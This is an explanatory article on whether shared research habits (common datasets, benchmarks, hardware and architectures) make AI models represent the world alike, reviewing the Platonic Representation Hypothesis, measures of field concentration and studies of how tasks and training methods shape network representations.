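# Sociological bias in machine-learning research: do researchers' shared choices make AI models represent the world alike?

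## What is the claim that research habits make AI models alike?

Sociological bias in machine-learning research is the effect on AI models of choices that their builders share for social, institutional or practical reasons. "Bias" here means an influence on which models people build, not prejudice in what the models write. The idea is part of a debate about why AI models with different designs and training data often organise the same inputs in similar ways. Some researchers hold that the models are all learning the structure of the world. Others answer that the builders rely on much the same data, tests, designs and chips, which could make the models alike whatever the world is like.

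These models are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers to increase a quantity called the objective, such as accuracy at naming the object in a photograph or at predicting the next word of a text. As a network computes its output, it turns the input into a long list of numbers, or vector, which is called its representation of the input.

Suppose two models each receive the same four photographs: a beagle on a lawn, a wolf in snow, a cat on a sofa and a lawnmower on a lawn. Within one model, two photographs count as alike if their vectors point in similar directions. The first model might place the beagle nearest to the wolf, while the second might place it nearest to the lawnmower because both pictures are mostly grass. Comparing the two models' raw numbers would not reveal this difference. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) explain in *The Representational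 Alignment Hypothesis* that even the same algorithm run twice on the same data gives "cat" two different vectors, because each run starts from random values. How each vector relates to all the others does carry over.

So researchers compare the relations. With a thousand photographs instead of four, they can list each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in each model and count how many appear on both lists. The average fraction shared, between 0 and 1, is one measure of representational similarity, the degree to which two models represent the same inputs as alike. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described the general approach as measuring "the similarity of similarities". Convergence is the further claim that this similarity increases as models grow larger or more capable.

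### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The debate took its present form when four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this version, the prisoners are the models, and the shadows are images and text produced by the ordinary world. Phillip Isola, the senior member of the group, told Quanta Magazine that a language model and a vision model should agree "because they're both shadows of the same world".

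In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on 19 image-classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then used 1,000 photographs of places to measure how often models of similar ability represented the same photographs as close to one another. This overlap was greater among models that solved many tasks than among those that solved few.

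The experiment varied the models' training data much more than their design, though. Sixty of the 78 models were ResNets, a long-established family of image networks, and had learned by contrastive training, which pushes a network to give matching inputs similar vectors. These sixty differed mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic. The rest were 17 vision transformers, a newer design, and one untrained ResNet.

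In the second experiment, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then checked whether each image's neighbours matched its caption's neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it agreed with the vision models. Similarity reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. The group left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Back into Plato's Cave* that chance alone would give about 0.01 on this test, so the agreement is real but modest.

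This second result is the stronger evidence, for a reason Quanta Magazine explains. If several models learn from one dataset and the stronger ones agree more, they may just be better at picking up that dataset's quirks. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that something behind the data is responsible, and agreement between models trained only on pictures and models trained only on text is better still.

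Later work has partly weakened this result. When Koepke and colleagues drew neighbours from 15 million captioned images instead of 1,024, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore seem to agree on broad categories but differ on finer distinctions. The same team found that, among newer language models, those with higher scores on reasoning tests no longer agree more with vision models. Researchers still dispute how much convergence remains after various corrections to the measures, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, regard agreement on overall structure as an open question.

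Huh and colleagues also offered three explanations of why models would converge.

- **Many tasks.** Every task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones can succeed in countless ways, while one that must also name animals and judge distances has fewer ways open to it. Training on more tasks and more data shrinks the set of workable solutions, so two models are likelier to land on the same one.
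- **Large capacity.** If a best representation exists for a given objective, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks may settle on different compromises. Larger networks can both reach the optimum.
- **A preference for simple solutions.** A very large network could fit its data in many convoluted ways. Networks tend towards simple fits, however, and the group expects this tendency to strengthen with size.

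All three explanations describe how a search narrows once somebody has set the tasks, the data and the objective. The argument from capacity assumes that the models share an objective, or have objectives with similar best solutions. If most laboratories set similar tasks, their models should develop similar representations, whether or not those tasks are a fair sample of the tasks that arise in the world. Ramidi and Scharp object instead that the three explanations account for growth in shared structure but not for why there is any to begin with.

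### The passage on sociological bias

Huh and colleagues recognized part of this problem. Their list of limitations includes a three-sentence paragraph headed "Sociological bias in producing AI models". They begin with the general point that researchers' biases and collective preferences have shaped which models exist, then make two claims worth separating, as Strad does in a short forum post, *Are AI Models Escaping Plato's Cave?*

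One claim is that researchers often try, openly or not, to build systems that reason and perform as people do, and that this could steer models towards human-like representations "even if other kinds of intelligence are in fact possible". For example, researchers train networks on the same tasks that evolution shaped human vision to perform, such as picking out and classifying objects. Huh and colleagues mention this overlap elsewhere in the paper but don't connect it to researchers' aims.

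The claim also concerns researchers' shared tools. Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, while designs that run poorly on existing machines are dropped. The capsule network, a more modular and supposedly more brain-like design, may have lost out this way. According to *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025), it looked worse than it should have, partly because programming frameworks catered so heavily to standard networks.

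The two claims lead to different predictions. If human-like aims make models alike, models should resemble people as well as one another, and a field with other goals could avoid the effect while using the same chips. If hardware makes them alike, they should resemble one another whether or not they resemble people, and new hardware could weaken the effect without any change of goals. The paragraph contains no experiment testing either claim and no estimate of the size of either effect.

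In the same list, Huh and colleagues observe that robotics has not shown the same convergence as vision and language. They add that roboticists have no standard way of representing the state of the world, and that costly, slow hardware limits the amount and variety of their training data. This evidence is hard to interpret because it fits both accounts. The Platonic explanation is that robotics models have not yet been trained on enough data, while the sociological account would expect models to differ in a field without shared conventions.

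A wider version of the proposal adds shared tasks, datasets and benchmarks (the standard tests by which researchers rank models) to shared aims and hardware. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out that the GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi language models all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a vast collection of web pages. They trained pairs of small models and varied how much their data or tasks overlapped. Pairs with more overlap of either kind generally had more similar representations, and the two kinds together had the strongest effect. Overlap is therefore a plausible mechanism, but the experiments did not measure how much of the similarity between large commercial models comes from it.

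Shared design may also matter before any learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models and found that untrained networks scored higher on similarity to one another (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). An untrained network has learned nothing about the world, so its similarity to another must come from the design, the inputs or the measure. Usama and Chang attribute much of the convergence to architecture, the layout of a network's parts. Their measure differs from the neighbour count above and can give high scores for reasons unrelated to learning, so the figures are better taken as a warning than as an estimate of how much architecture contributes.

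### World, corpus or shared design

Three explanations of the similarity are therefore in play, and they need sharper edges than the debate usually gives them.

The first is the structure of the world. Dogs resemble wolves more than they resemble lawnmowers, and any capable learner will pick that up from pictures, text or anything else that carries the information. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish a modest reading of this idea from a strong one. On the modest reading, models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. On the strong reading, they recover the structure of reality itself. Similarity scores are evidence only about the modest reading, because a score cannot show what a representation is about. If an internal state occurs for dogs, and also for horses in bad light, it might stand for dogs or for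 dog-like shapes, and even a perfect match between two models would not show which.

Another proposed cause of similarity is the structure of the corpus, meaning what people recorded, selected and used for training. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out this view in full. Its author accepts that models converge and thinks it unsurprising. A vision model learns about cars from photographs that people chose to take, and a language model learns about them from sentences that people chose to write, so both absorb the human way of dealing with cars. Ramidi and Scharp add that standard photographs capture only the light that human eyes can see, and that common image compression throws away details people tend not to notice.

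Their best example is the dragon. The English word "dragon" sits near "serpent" and "monster" in a model's vectors, the Portuguese word has the corresponding neighbours, and pictures of dragons sit near pictures of serpents. Dragons don't exist, so this shared structure comes from what people wrote and drew.

A defender of the world explanation can reply that narrow datasets are a temporary limitation, and that pooling photographs with satellite images, medical scans and protein structures should remove the human slant. *An Ontology of Representations* answers that people designed all the instruments that collect these data and decided where to point them, so the pool is still the world as measured by humans. The corpus is therefore never neutral, but the slant may still be too small to change which things a model treats as alike.

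The third explanation is shared design choices: architecture, objective, training method, data selection, and the benchmarks researchers use to decide which models to keep. The habit of training on Common Crawl counts as a design choice, although what Common Crawl contains is a fact about the corpus.

The explanations make different predictions about a model built by a community with different research habits, but nobody has observed such a model. The community might train it on the same human records, using unfamiliar architectures, objectives and hardware. Or it might apply today's methods to records of the same world made by creatures with other senses and interests.

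| Main source of similarity | Different design habits, same human records | Same design habits, different records of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the world | Model resembles existing ones | Model resembles existing ones, if the records carry enough information |
| Structure of the corpus | Model resembles existing ones | Model differs |
| Shared design choices | Model differs | Model resembles existing ones |

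The first row applies only to capable systems that perform well on many tasks, because Huh and colleagues limit their argument to those. A narrow system might perform adequately using its own shortcuts.

Ramidi and Scharp imagine a more extreme case, an intelligence from another planet with different senses and a different environment. If its representations matched those of models on Earth, that would strongly support the world explanation. A mismatch would be less informative, because the alien's surroundings, records and methods would all differ from those on Earth, and nobody could tell which difference caused it.

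Each row of the table describes a pure case, but the truth could easily be a mixture. Two models may group beagles with wolves because the animals really are alike, do so in fine detail because people photograph dogs so often, and separate one breed from another because a popular benchmark rewards it. The sources also influence one another. The world shapes what people record, and researchers may share a design because it captures something real about the world. In that case, the world's structure partly explains the design's popularity, even though the two seem to be competing explanations. The useful question is how much each source contributes to each feature of a representation.

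Comparing existing models can only partly answer that question. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models and found that neither architecture, objective nor training data alone accounted for what the models shared. But they define shared structure relative to the models they compared, as any such study must. A research habit common to all 162 models could make every pair more similar, and comparisons within the set would not reveal it.

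## How concentrated are the field's choices, and what keeps them that way?

Researchers' habits can make models alike only if researchers share those habits to an unusual degree. Several teams have tried to measure how widely they are shared by counting what papers are about, which datasets they use and which tests companies quote. Their counts consistently show that computer science has moved heavily towards AI, but are much less consistent on whether people who work on AI have become more alike in what they do.

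### Topics and people

The largest count is in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026). It covers 7.2 million English-language computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, taken from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. The team extracted the ten most distinctive words from each abstract, meaning words that appear often in that abstract but seldom in others from the same year. They then measured how unevenly each year's papers were spread over these keywords, using the Gini coefficient, which is better known as a measure of income inequality.

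The coefficient runs from 0, when everything has an equal share, to 1, when one thing has it all. For example, if a research community has four datasets and its papers use them twenty times in total, each dataset is used five times on average. The coefficient is the average difference in uses across all pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average number of uses, which here is ten.

| Uses of each dataset | Average gap | Gini coefficient |
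|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12, 5, 2, 1 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 20, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 1 |

In the middle row the six gaps are 7, 10, 11, 3, 4 and 1, which average 6. (This version includes a correction for small samples, which hardly matters for a vocabulary of thousands of words.)

For keywords, the coefficient stayed near 0.26 through the spread of the web, the smartphone and the first big successes of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). It began to rise in 2017, the year researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and reached 0.33 within eight years. The rise also began in 2017 when the team extracted five or fifteen keywords per abstract instead of ten. Citations became more unequal too, with their coefficient rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

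Much of the rise in keyword concentration could come from AI's growth rather than from narrowing inside AI. AI papers made up 40% of computer science in 2017 and over 55% in 2025, so words common among AI researchers will take a larger share of the total even if they explore as many ideas as before. Lu and colleagues also tracked new ideas, which they defined as nouns that had never before appeared in at least ten papers a year for two years running. The share of new ideas jumped after the breakthroughs of 2012 and 2017, especially in AI, then fell each time. The keyword figures are therefore good evidence that computer science has shifted toward AI, but they only weakly support the claim that AI researchers have converged on one way of building models.

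The team also followed 3.7 million authors and labelled each one, year by year, by the subfield in which they published most: AI, systems or theory. Of 918,862 changes of label, 54% ended in AI, but AI was already a very large subfield, so many moves would have ended there anyway. Comparing arrivals with departures is a fairer test. Every move into AI began in another subfield, so at most 46% of moves began in AI, and arrivals outnumbered departures by at least 70,000 over the whole period. This is a real drift towards AI, though a much gentler one than the 54% suggests. The labels are also broad, so somebody who leaves operating systems for AI might go on to study language models or robot planning.

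Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared whole papers instead of abstracts. Using 2.5 million papers from five disciplines, published between 2015 and 2025, they measured how much randomly chosen pairs overlapped in words and technical terms. The overlap hardly changed in physics and mathematics, but in computer science it grew at a nearly constant rate, which the team attributes to the discipline concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. This agrees with Lu and colleagues on the direction of change but not on its timing, since the overlap was already growing in 2015, before the keyword coefficient moved.

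The same study shows how standard wording can distort any measure of this kind. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to be converging quickly after 2022, just when language models came into wide use. But a large part of the terms responsible came from standard passages about licences, data sharing and authors' contributions. Removing 105 of these phrases brought the trend close to the flat lines for physics and mathematics, which suggests that the papers had converged much more in format than in subject.

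Computer-science papers have also become more standard in format. The share that follow a common order of five sections, from abstract to references, rose from 25% to 55%, and the share that follow a stricter order of seven sections rose from 1% to 19%. Bekkerman and colleagues show the filtered results only for the two biomedical fields, so format could explain part of the trend in computer science. Format is less likely to explain the keyword result, because abstracts rarely contain licence statements or section headings.

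### Datasets and benchmarks

Datasets and benchmarks affect models more directly than topics do, because researchers train models on datasets and use benchmarks to choose between designs. The best-known measurement of their concentration is now mainly of historical interest. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine-learning papers and datasets that researchers at Facebook created and the wider community helped to fill. They computed a Gini coefficient of dataset use within each of 133 research tasks, such as face recognition or judging the sentiment of a text, for the years 2015 to 2020.

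Adjusted for the size and age of each task's community, the coefficient rose by about 0.11 over the period. The median task reached 0.60 in 2020, the same value as in the middle row of the table above, where one of four datasets accounts for twelve of twenty uses. Researchers also borrowed datasets from other tasks. In the typical computer-vision community, about 72% of papers that used datasets relied on ones made for another task. At the extreme, only 7.5% of image-generation papers tested models on data designed for generating images. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

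In language research, concentration grew more slowly, or perhaps not at all, depending on the statistical model, and the typical community borrowed datasets only about 27% of the time. Koch and colleagues could not determine why, but they suggest that text may be cheaper to collect and label, or that the larger language communities were better able to support their own datasets.

A high Gini coefficient can mean that a few datasets dominate a field, or only that the field has many little-used ones. In the earlier example of a community with four datasets, each used five times, the coefficient is 0. If researchers then publish four more datasets and each is used once, it rises to 0.38, although nobody has abandoned the original four. Something similar happened between 2015 and 2020, when communities kept creating datasets that few others used. Koch and colleagues report that the trend towards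 concentration largely held under other measures, so it is probably more than an artefact of the coefficient.

Trends since 2020 are harder to judge because later studies count different things. In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the datasets named in 104,482 papers from 22 conferences. Use of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, peaked in 2022. Use of MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and of GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, rose sharply from 2023. The share of papers that present a benchmark also grew, from 10% in 2022 to 18% in 2025, giving researchers many more benchmarks to choose from.

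A similar turnover had happened before. According to *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), researchers created language benchmarks at an accelerating rate from 2015 to 2018, and larger numbers fell out of use from 2020.

The clearest evidence against a single shared target comes from the companies that build the largest models. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 major builders highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 63% appeared in only one builder's releases, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Only a few were widely used, including GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

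This finding has two limitations. Baack and colleagues argue that companies consider the market when choosing which results to advertise, and the companies' engineers may use other tests to decide between designs. Benchmarks with different names can also cover much the same content. Baack and colleagues found that many tests of supposedly general knowledge or reasoning consist mostly of science and mathematics questions, so eleven builders with eleven different lists might still be pushing their models towards similar skills.

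Smaller fields can be scattered too. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) covers 143 papers on models of satellite images and other data about the Earth's surface. Of these papers, 35% use none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The field also has the crowded fringe described in the worked example, as the number of benchmarks found in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Benchmark use is this scattered despite a Gini coefficient of 0.51, which might suggest a common core.

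Influence over benchmarks may be more concentrated than their use. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, compared a catalogue of 418 models with a registry of benchmarks. The number of organizations releasing models had grown from a handful to more than 150, but credit for influential benchmarks, measured by citations and code popularity, was more concentrated. The paper gives the Gini coefficient for this influence as 0.89 in one place and 0.675 in another, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The concentration showed no statistically significant trend over time.

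### Why benchmarks hold the field together

Nearly all researchers judge models by tests, though no single test dominates. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews, archives and publication counts to trace this habit to the 1980s. Until then, AI researchers had pursued rival theories of intelligence with no agreed way to choose between them. Funders lost patience when the early promises failed.

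DARPA, the American military's research agency, still wanted computers that could transcribe speech. In 1985 Allen Sears, one of its programme managers, proposed a contest in which each team would run its program on previously unseen recordings. The team that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. The first contest, in 1987, was between a program of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model from BBN Technologies. The statistical model won narrowly, and a year later, after five more teams had joined, it won decisively.

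Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and the contest overturned that prejudice after years of argument had failed to. Researchers came to trust the method, partly because people who disagreed about what intelligence is could still agree on who had the better score. The practice spread from speech to text and images, and a top score became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main machine-learning venues. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, goes further and describes benchmarks as the only thing that moderates the field's scientific activity. It adds that nobody quite knows why benchmarks should give reliable rankings when researchers reuse them so heavily.

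The same arrangement makes it risky to work on anything unusual. A doctoral student with a year to produce a paper might adjust the best existing model and gain half a point on a well-known benchmark, enough to publish. An entirely new design, however promising, might at first score five points below the best model. Koch and Peterson conclude that the safest career choice is to start from the current leading model and make small changes.

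Comparisons between established and new designs are also less equal than they look. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an established design benefits from years of work on its settings, training recipes and software. Researchers have to recreate much of this for a new design before anyone can compare the two fairly. Their main example is machine translation. Neural networks for translation existed by 1997, but an older statistical approach remained dominant until the mid-2010s, when better chips, more data and better training methods let neural systems catch up quickly. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually confirmed the newer approach, but they object to the delay and to the possible loss of other ideas during similar delays.

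Koch and Peterson's counts of publications from 1993 to 2018 suggest that the field narrowed because its enormous growth was in deep learning, not because researchers abandoned other methods in large numbers. From 2013, papers on deep learning multiplied, while papers on rival methods continued at roughly their old rate.

Training larger networks on more data also suited companies that wanted predictable returns, because it improved scores fairly consistently. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that this approach at least guarantees some improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. Google and Facebook had the data and computers it required, and university researchers increasingly depended on the models and equipment that such companies provided.

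A later revision of the history, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a loop. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large neural networks are exceptionally accurate. But these networks are also hard to understand, so they are difficult to judge in other ways, such as by whether a theory explains how they work, and the benchmark score then carries even more weight. The loop would help explain why the field keeps relying on benchmarks while particular tests come and go. According to Lotfi and colleagues, models were close to the maximum score on most leading benchmarks by mid-2026, and the usual response has been to write harder ones.

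A simulation by Cebrian and colleagues supports the idea that something beyond the popularity of particular benchmarks shapes the field's choices. Its simulated researchers either create a new benchmark or pick an existing one, strongly preferring those already popular. A single benchmark dominates only if new ones are extremely rare, and its dominance collapses once about one researcher in 10,000 creates a new one. Real researchers create them far more often, which fits the scattered lists in the company releases.

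Peer review may add to this concentration. Several large conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more papers. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom were very prolific. Accepted papers clustered more around the prolific authors' tastes as the rule became stronger. The model is very simple, with settings chosen by hand, and the team present it to show that the effect is possible rather than to forecast it.

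### The hardware lottery

Hooker's hardware lottery is a different kind of pressure, which would operate even if every researcher were adventurous and every reviewer open-minded. Hooker's main historical example is the neural network, and Koch and Peterson describe most of the steps in that history.

By 1989 Yann LeCun had built LeNet, a network for recognizing images. Training such a network means repeatedly comparing its answer with the right one, working backwards to find how each adjustable number contributed to the error, and changing all the numbers slightly to reduce it. The processors of the time did these calculations one after another, which was slow, and custom chips that could do many at once were too expensive. By the early 2000s most researchers preferred other methods, especially support vector machines, which were easier to train and came with mathematical guarantees.

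Meanwhile, people who played computer games were paying for the development of graphics cards. These cards draw scenes quickly by performing many simple calculations at the same time. Training a neural network also consists largely of simple calculations that can run at the same time, although nobody had designed the cards for this. In 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics cards could speed up training enormously. In 2012 AlexNet, a network trained on such cards, won the annual ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's.

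AlexNet had nearly the same design as LeNet. The main changes were in its size, from about 10,000 adjustable numbers to 60 million, and in the supply of labelled photographs. Rival methods could not make as much use of graphics cards or the data. An idea that had fallen out of favour for lack of suitable equipment became the leading approach once that equipment existed.

When a design succeeds, laboratories buy more of the chips that suit it, and programmers write software for the operations it needs. A new design that relies on different operations runs slowly with these chips and software. With the same budget, its inventors can train only a smaller version, or train it for less time, so it scores worse and attracts fewer people to improve it. The capsule network seems to have met this obstacle, since the available software suited it poorly.

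The transformer fits the chips especially well because, during training, it compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. The recurrent networks that came before it read a text one word at a time and update a running summary. They cannot start the calculation for the hundredth word until they have finished the ninety-ninth, which leaves most of a parallel chip idle.

Doubling the length of a passage doubles the work for a recurrent network but quadruples the number of comparisons in a transformer. This would be a serious handicap for long texts on a machine that did one sum at a time. The extra arithmetic was well worth doing on a parallel chip, and the transformer was also more accurate. Koch and Peterson see essentially no major innovation in network design between 2017 and 2021.

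It is hard to say how much of this outcome is due to the chips. Lotfi and colleagues write that compatibility with existing hardware and software shapes which ideas succeed as much as scientific merit does, but they do not measure either influence. Measuring them would require rerunning history with different chips, or at least building hardware and software for a neglected design.

### Do winning designs win on merit?

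A simple alternative explanation is that researchers share designs because those designs work. Engineers also build bridges in similar ways, and few people would call that a sociological bias. The history partly supports this explanation. The statistical model won DARPA's contest against many experts' expectations, and AlexNet's winning margin was too large to be explained by fashion.

Repeated invention could be stronger evidence, because it would show people reaching the same design without copying. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, lists 14 features of neural networks, each invented three to five times by different research groups. They include attention, which lets a network give some parts of its input more weight than others; normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a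 network within a manageable range; and gating, which controls how much information passes from one stage to the next. Spiro counts five separate inventions of each of these three, and four under a stricter rule that requires different areas of application and no shared authors.

Spiro compares this to the evolution of eyes in unrelated animals and concludes that the available solutions matter more than how anyone searches for them. If so, a community with quite different habits would eventually have found attention and normalization too.

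Spiro admits that the comparison with animals fails because research groups are less independent of each other than separate species are. The inventions come from about twenty major groups, whose members attend the same conferences and read the same preprints, so ideas may have passed between them without being cited. Spiro therefore treats the counts as upper bounds.

A second difficulty is that, even if the inventions were separate, the groups used similar chips, trained their networks by the same general method and competed for scores on benchmarks. Two teams that had never heard of each other might both invent normalization because both were training deep networks by working backwards from errors, and such networks are hard to train when their internal numbers grow or shrink too far. That would show that normalization is a good solution for networks of this kind, but a community that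 trained its models in some other way might not need it.

Spiro's other evidence has a similar limit. The preprint compiles published experiments in which researchers removed one component from a network and measured the effect. Of 568 such removals, 68% made performance worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. Most components do seem to help. But researchers usually publish these experiments to show that a component matters, and they remove it from a network whose other parts they have already adjusted to work with it. The share of improvements also depends on how Spiro collected the data. The 140 experiments gathered by hand were all removals, and none improved performance. Of the 795 that a language model extracted from papers, which also included substitutions and smaller changes, 15% improved it.

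LeNet and AlexNet are a more informative case, because their shared design had much the same virtues in 1989 as in 2012, yet moved from the margins of the field to its centre. Its success therefore depended on conditions as well as quality. Someone who credits the design's merit could reply that making good use of plentiful data and computing power is itself a virtue, perhaps the most important one. That seems to explain why researchers were wise to choose neural networks in 2012. But the record of winners can't show whether other designs would have done as well with the same years of tuning and chips made to suit them, because those designs never received that investment.

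So merit probably explains much of the field's agreement, but the agreement is still a problem for the debate about convergence. Researchers may all have adopted one good design when several others were equally good. Their models would then share features peculiar to that design, as well as what models of any good design would have learned.

### From shared research to similar models

These counts don't show whether models represent the world alike, because none of them involves looking inside a model. They describe papers, datasets and press releases, which correspond unevenly to the models people build. A company that quietly changed its training data could alter a widely used model without affecting the figures. A thousand papers about one published model would raise the concentration of keywords without adding a new model. Spiro's catalogue of 125 named architectures from 2012 to 2024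 has the opposite problem, since it counts a design once whether one laboratory uses it or thousands do.

Shared habits don't necessarily produce similar representations either. Two networks can earn the same benchmark score while one places the beagle near the wolf and the other near the lawnmower. And if the world explanation is right, a field with varied habits could still produce similar models.

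Comparing dataset concentration with model similarity would be more informative. Reliance on a few datasets grew within many vision tasks between 2015 and 2020, but at different rates. If this reliance makes models more alike, similarity should have increased most in the tasks where concentration grew fastest, even among models of equal ability. The studies of concentration do not include that comparison.

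## How could a research choice shape what a model represents?

Researchers' shared choices could affect a model's representations in at least four ways. The task determines which differences between inputs the model can discard without performing worse. The architecture and training method make some solutions more likely than others that fit the data equally well. Benchmarks influence which designs researchers keep using, and researchers may also adjust a design until its representations look the way they expected.

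A shared research choice can change what models represent without making them more alike. If many laboratories make a choice that moves every network towards the same solution, their models become more similar. Another choice might change each network in a direction that depends on chance differences in its training. The models would then differ from those that other choices would have produced, but they would resemble one another no more than before. Only the first kind of choice could help explain convergence.

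### The task sets what a model can ignore

A network trained only to detect grass can give the beagle on a lawn and the lawnmower on a lawn the same vector, because its training doesn't penalize it for confusing them. A network trained to name the main object must represent the two differently but can discard information about the grass. Either network may still keep information that its task doesn't require.

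The effect of a research choice is clearer in work on navigation, because theorists can compute the best representation for a simple task instead of training a network and seeing what it learns. Much of this work is meant to explain two kinds of cell in the brains of rats and other mammals. A place cell is typically active in one or a few spots in a room. A grid cell is active in many spots, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells come in groups, and the cells in a group share the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, the process of keeping track of your position from your own movements, as you do when crossing a dark room.

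Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, computed the best way for a small number of units to represent position. (A unit is one entry in a network's vector and corresponds loosely to a brain cell.) They varied whether the representation had to support path integration and how the objective rewarded telling positions apart. One version of the objective kept rewarding extra separation between positions that were already easy to distinguish. The other stopped once positions were distinguishable, which left more capacity for those that were still easy to confuse.

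| Objective | No path integration | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rewarding extra separation | Place cells | One group of grid cells |
| Stops once positions are distinguishable | Cells active in several irregular spots | Several groups of grid cells |

Path integration favours grids because it requires a rule for updating the representation after each step. Within a group of grid cells, the active cell and the direction of movement determine which cell becomes active next, wherever the animal is. With irregular cells, the network would need a separate rule for each combination of active cells.

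All four tasks could be called "representing position", yet their best answers differ. Two laboratories that share a task defined this precisely should get similar representations. The task's influence also depends on how many units the model has. When Dorrell and Whittington allowed more units than there were positions to distinguish, place cells were best for all four tasks. This gives some support to Huh and colleagues' argument that large networks agree more, although a model of photographs or text has far more possible inputs than units.

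### Different solutions behind the same output

Most tasks have several possible solutions, and the way researchers search influences which one they find. For example, visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures, each generated by a small network that computed the colour of each point from its position. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15. An evolutionary program then made altered copies of the networks behind the chosen pictures, changing connections and sometimes adding units. The site set no target, and one series of choices led to a picture of a skull.

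In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then made a copy with random connection strengths and used stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, to train it to reproduce the skull. The copy's skull looked the same as the original.

The two networks differed internally. Because the input is only a position, Kumar and colleagues could draw each unit's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, the skull's left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different units corresponded to its outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, most units showed irregular patches, and the symmetry appeared only in the final output.

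Kumar and colleagues also varied one connection at a time. In the evolved network, this could change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained copy it distorted the whole face. They say the copy has a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single regularity, and entangled because changing one part disturbs features that should be independent of it.

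The copy might contain orderly features spread across many units, which looking at units one by one would miss. Kumar and colleagues checked this by changing many connections together in random directions, and the difference between the networks remained. A more serious problem is that the two networks' histories differ in several ways. The evolved one grew gradually and had no fixed target, while the copy started at full size and had to match a given picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that evolution would also produce fractured networks if it aimed at one fixed objective. The experiment therefore shows that the search process affects how a network represents a picture, but not which part of the process is responsible.

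A follow-up study changed fewer things at once. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained networks to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, with and without an extra term in the training objective. The term rewards the drawing network for keeping its internal activity easy for a second network to compress and reconstruct. The drawings were nearly identical, but the networks trained with the extra term had more regular and symmetrical representations.

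The difference can also affect how quickly a network learns. Sheppard and colleagues trained transformers on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. When the extra term was added to a standard penalty on large connection strengths, the typical network needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve at least 99% of unseen problems.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to large models. Each Picbreeder network draws a single picture. For language models, Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, a model from 2020. It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. A few wrong answers from an old model are weak evidence about its internal structure.

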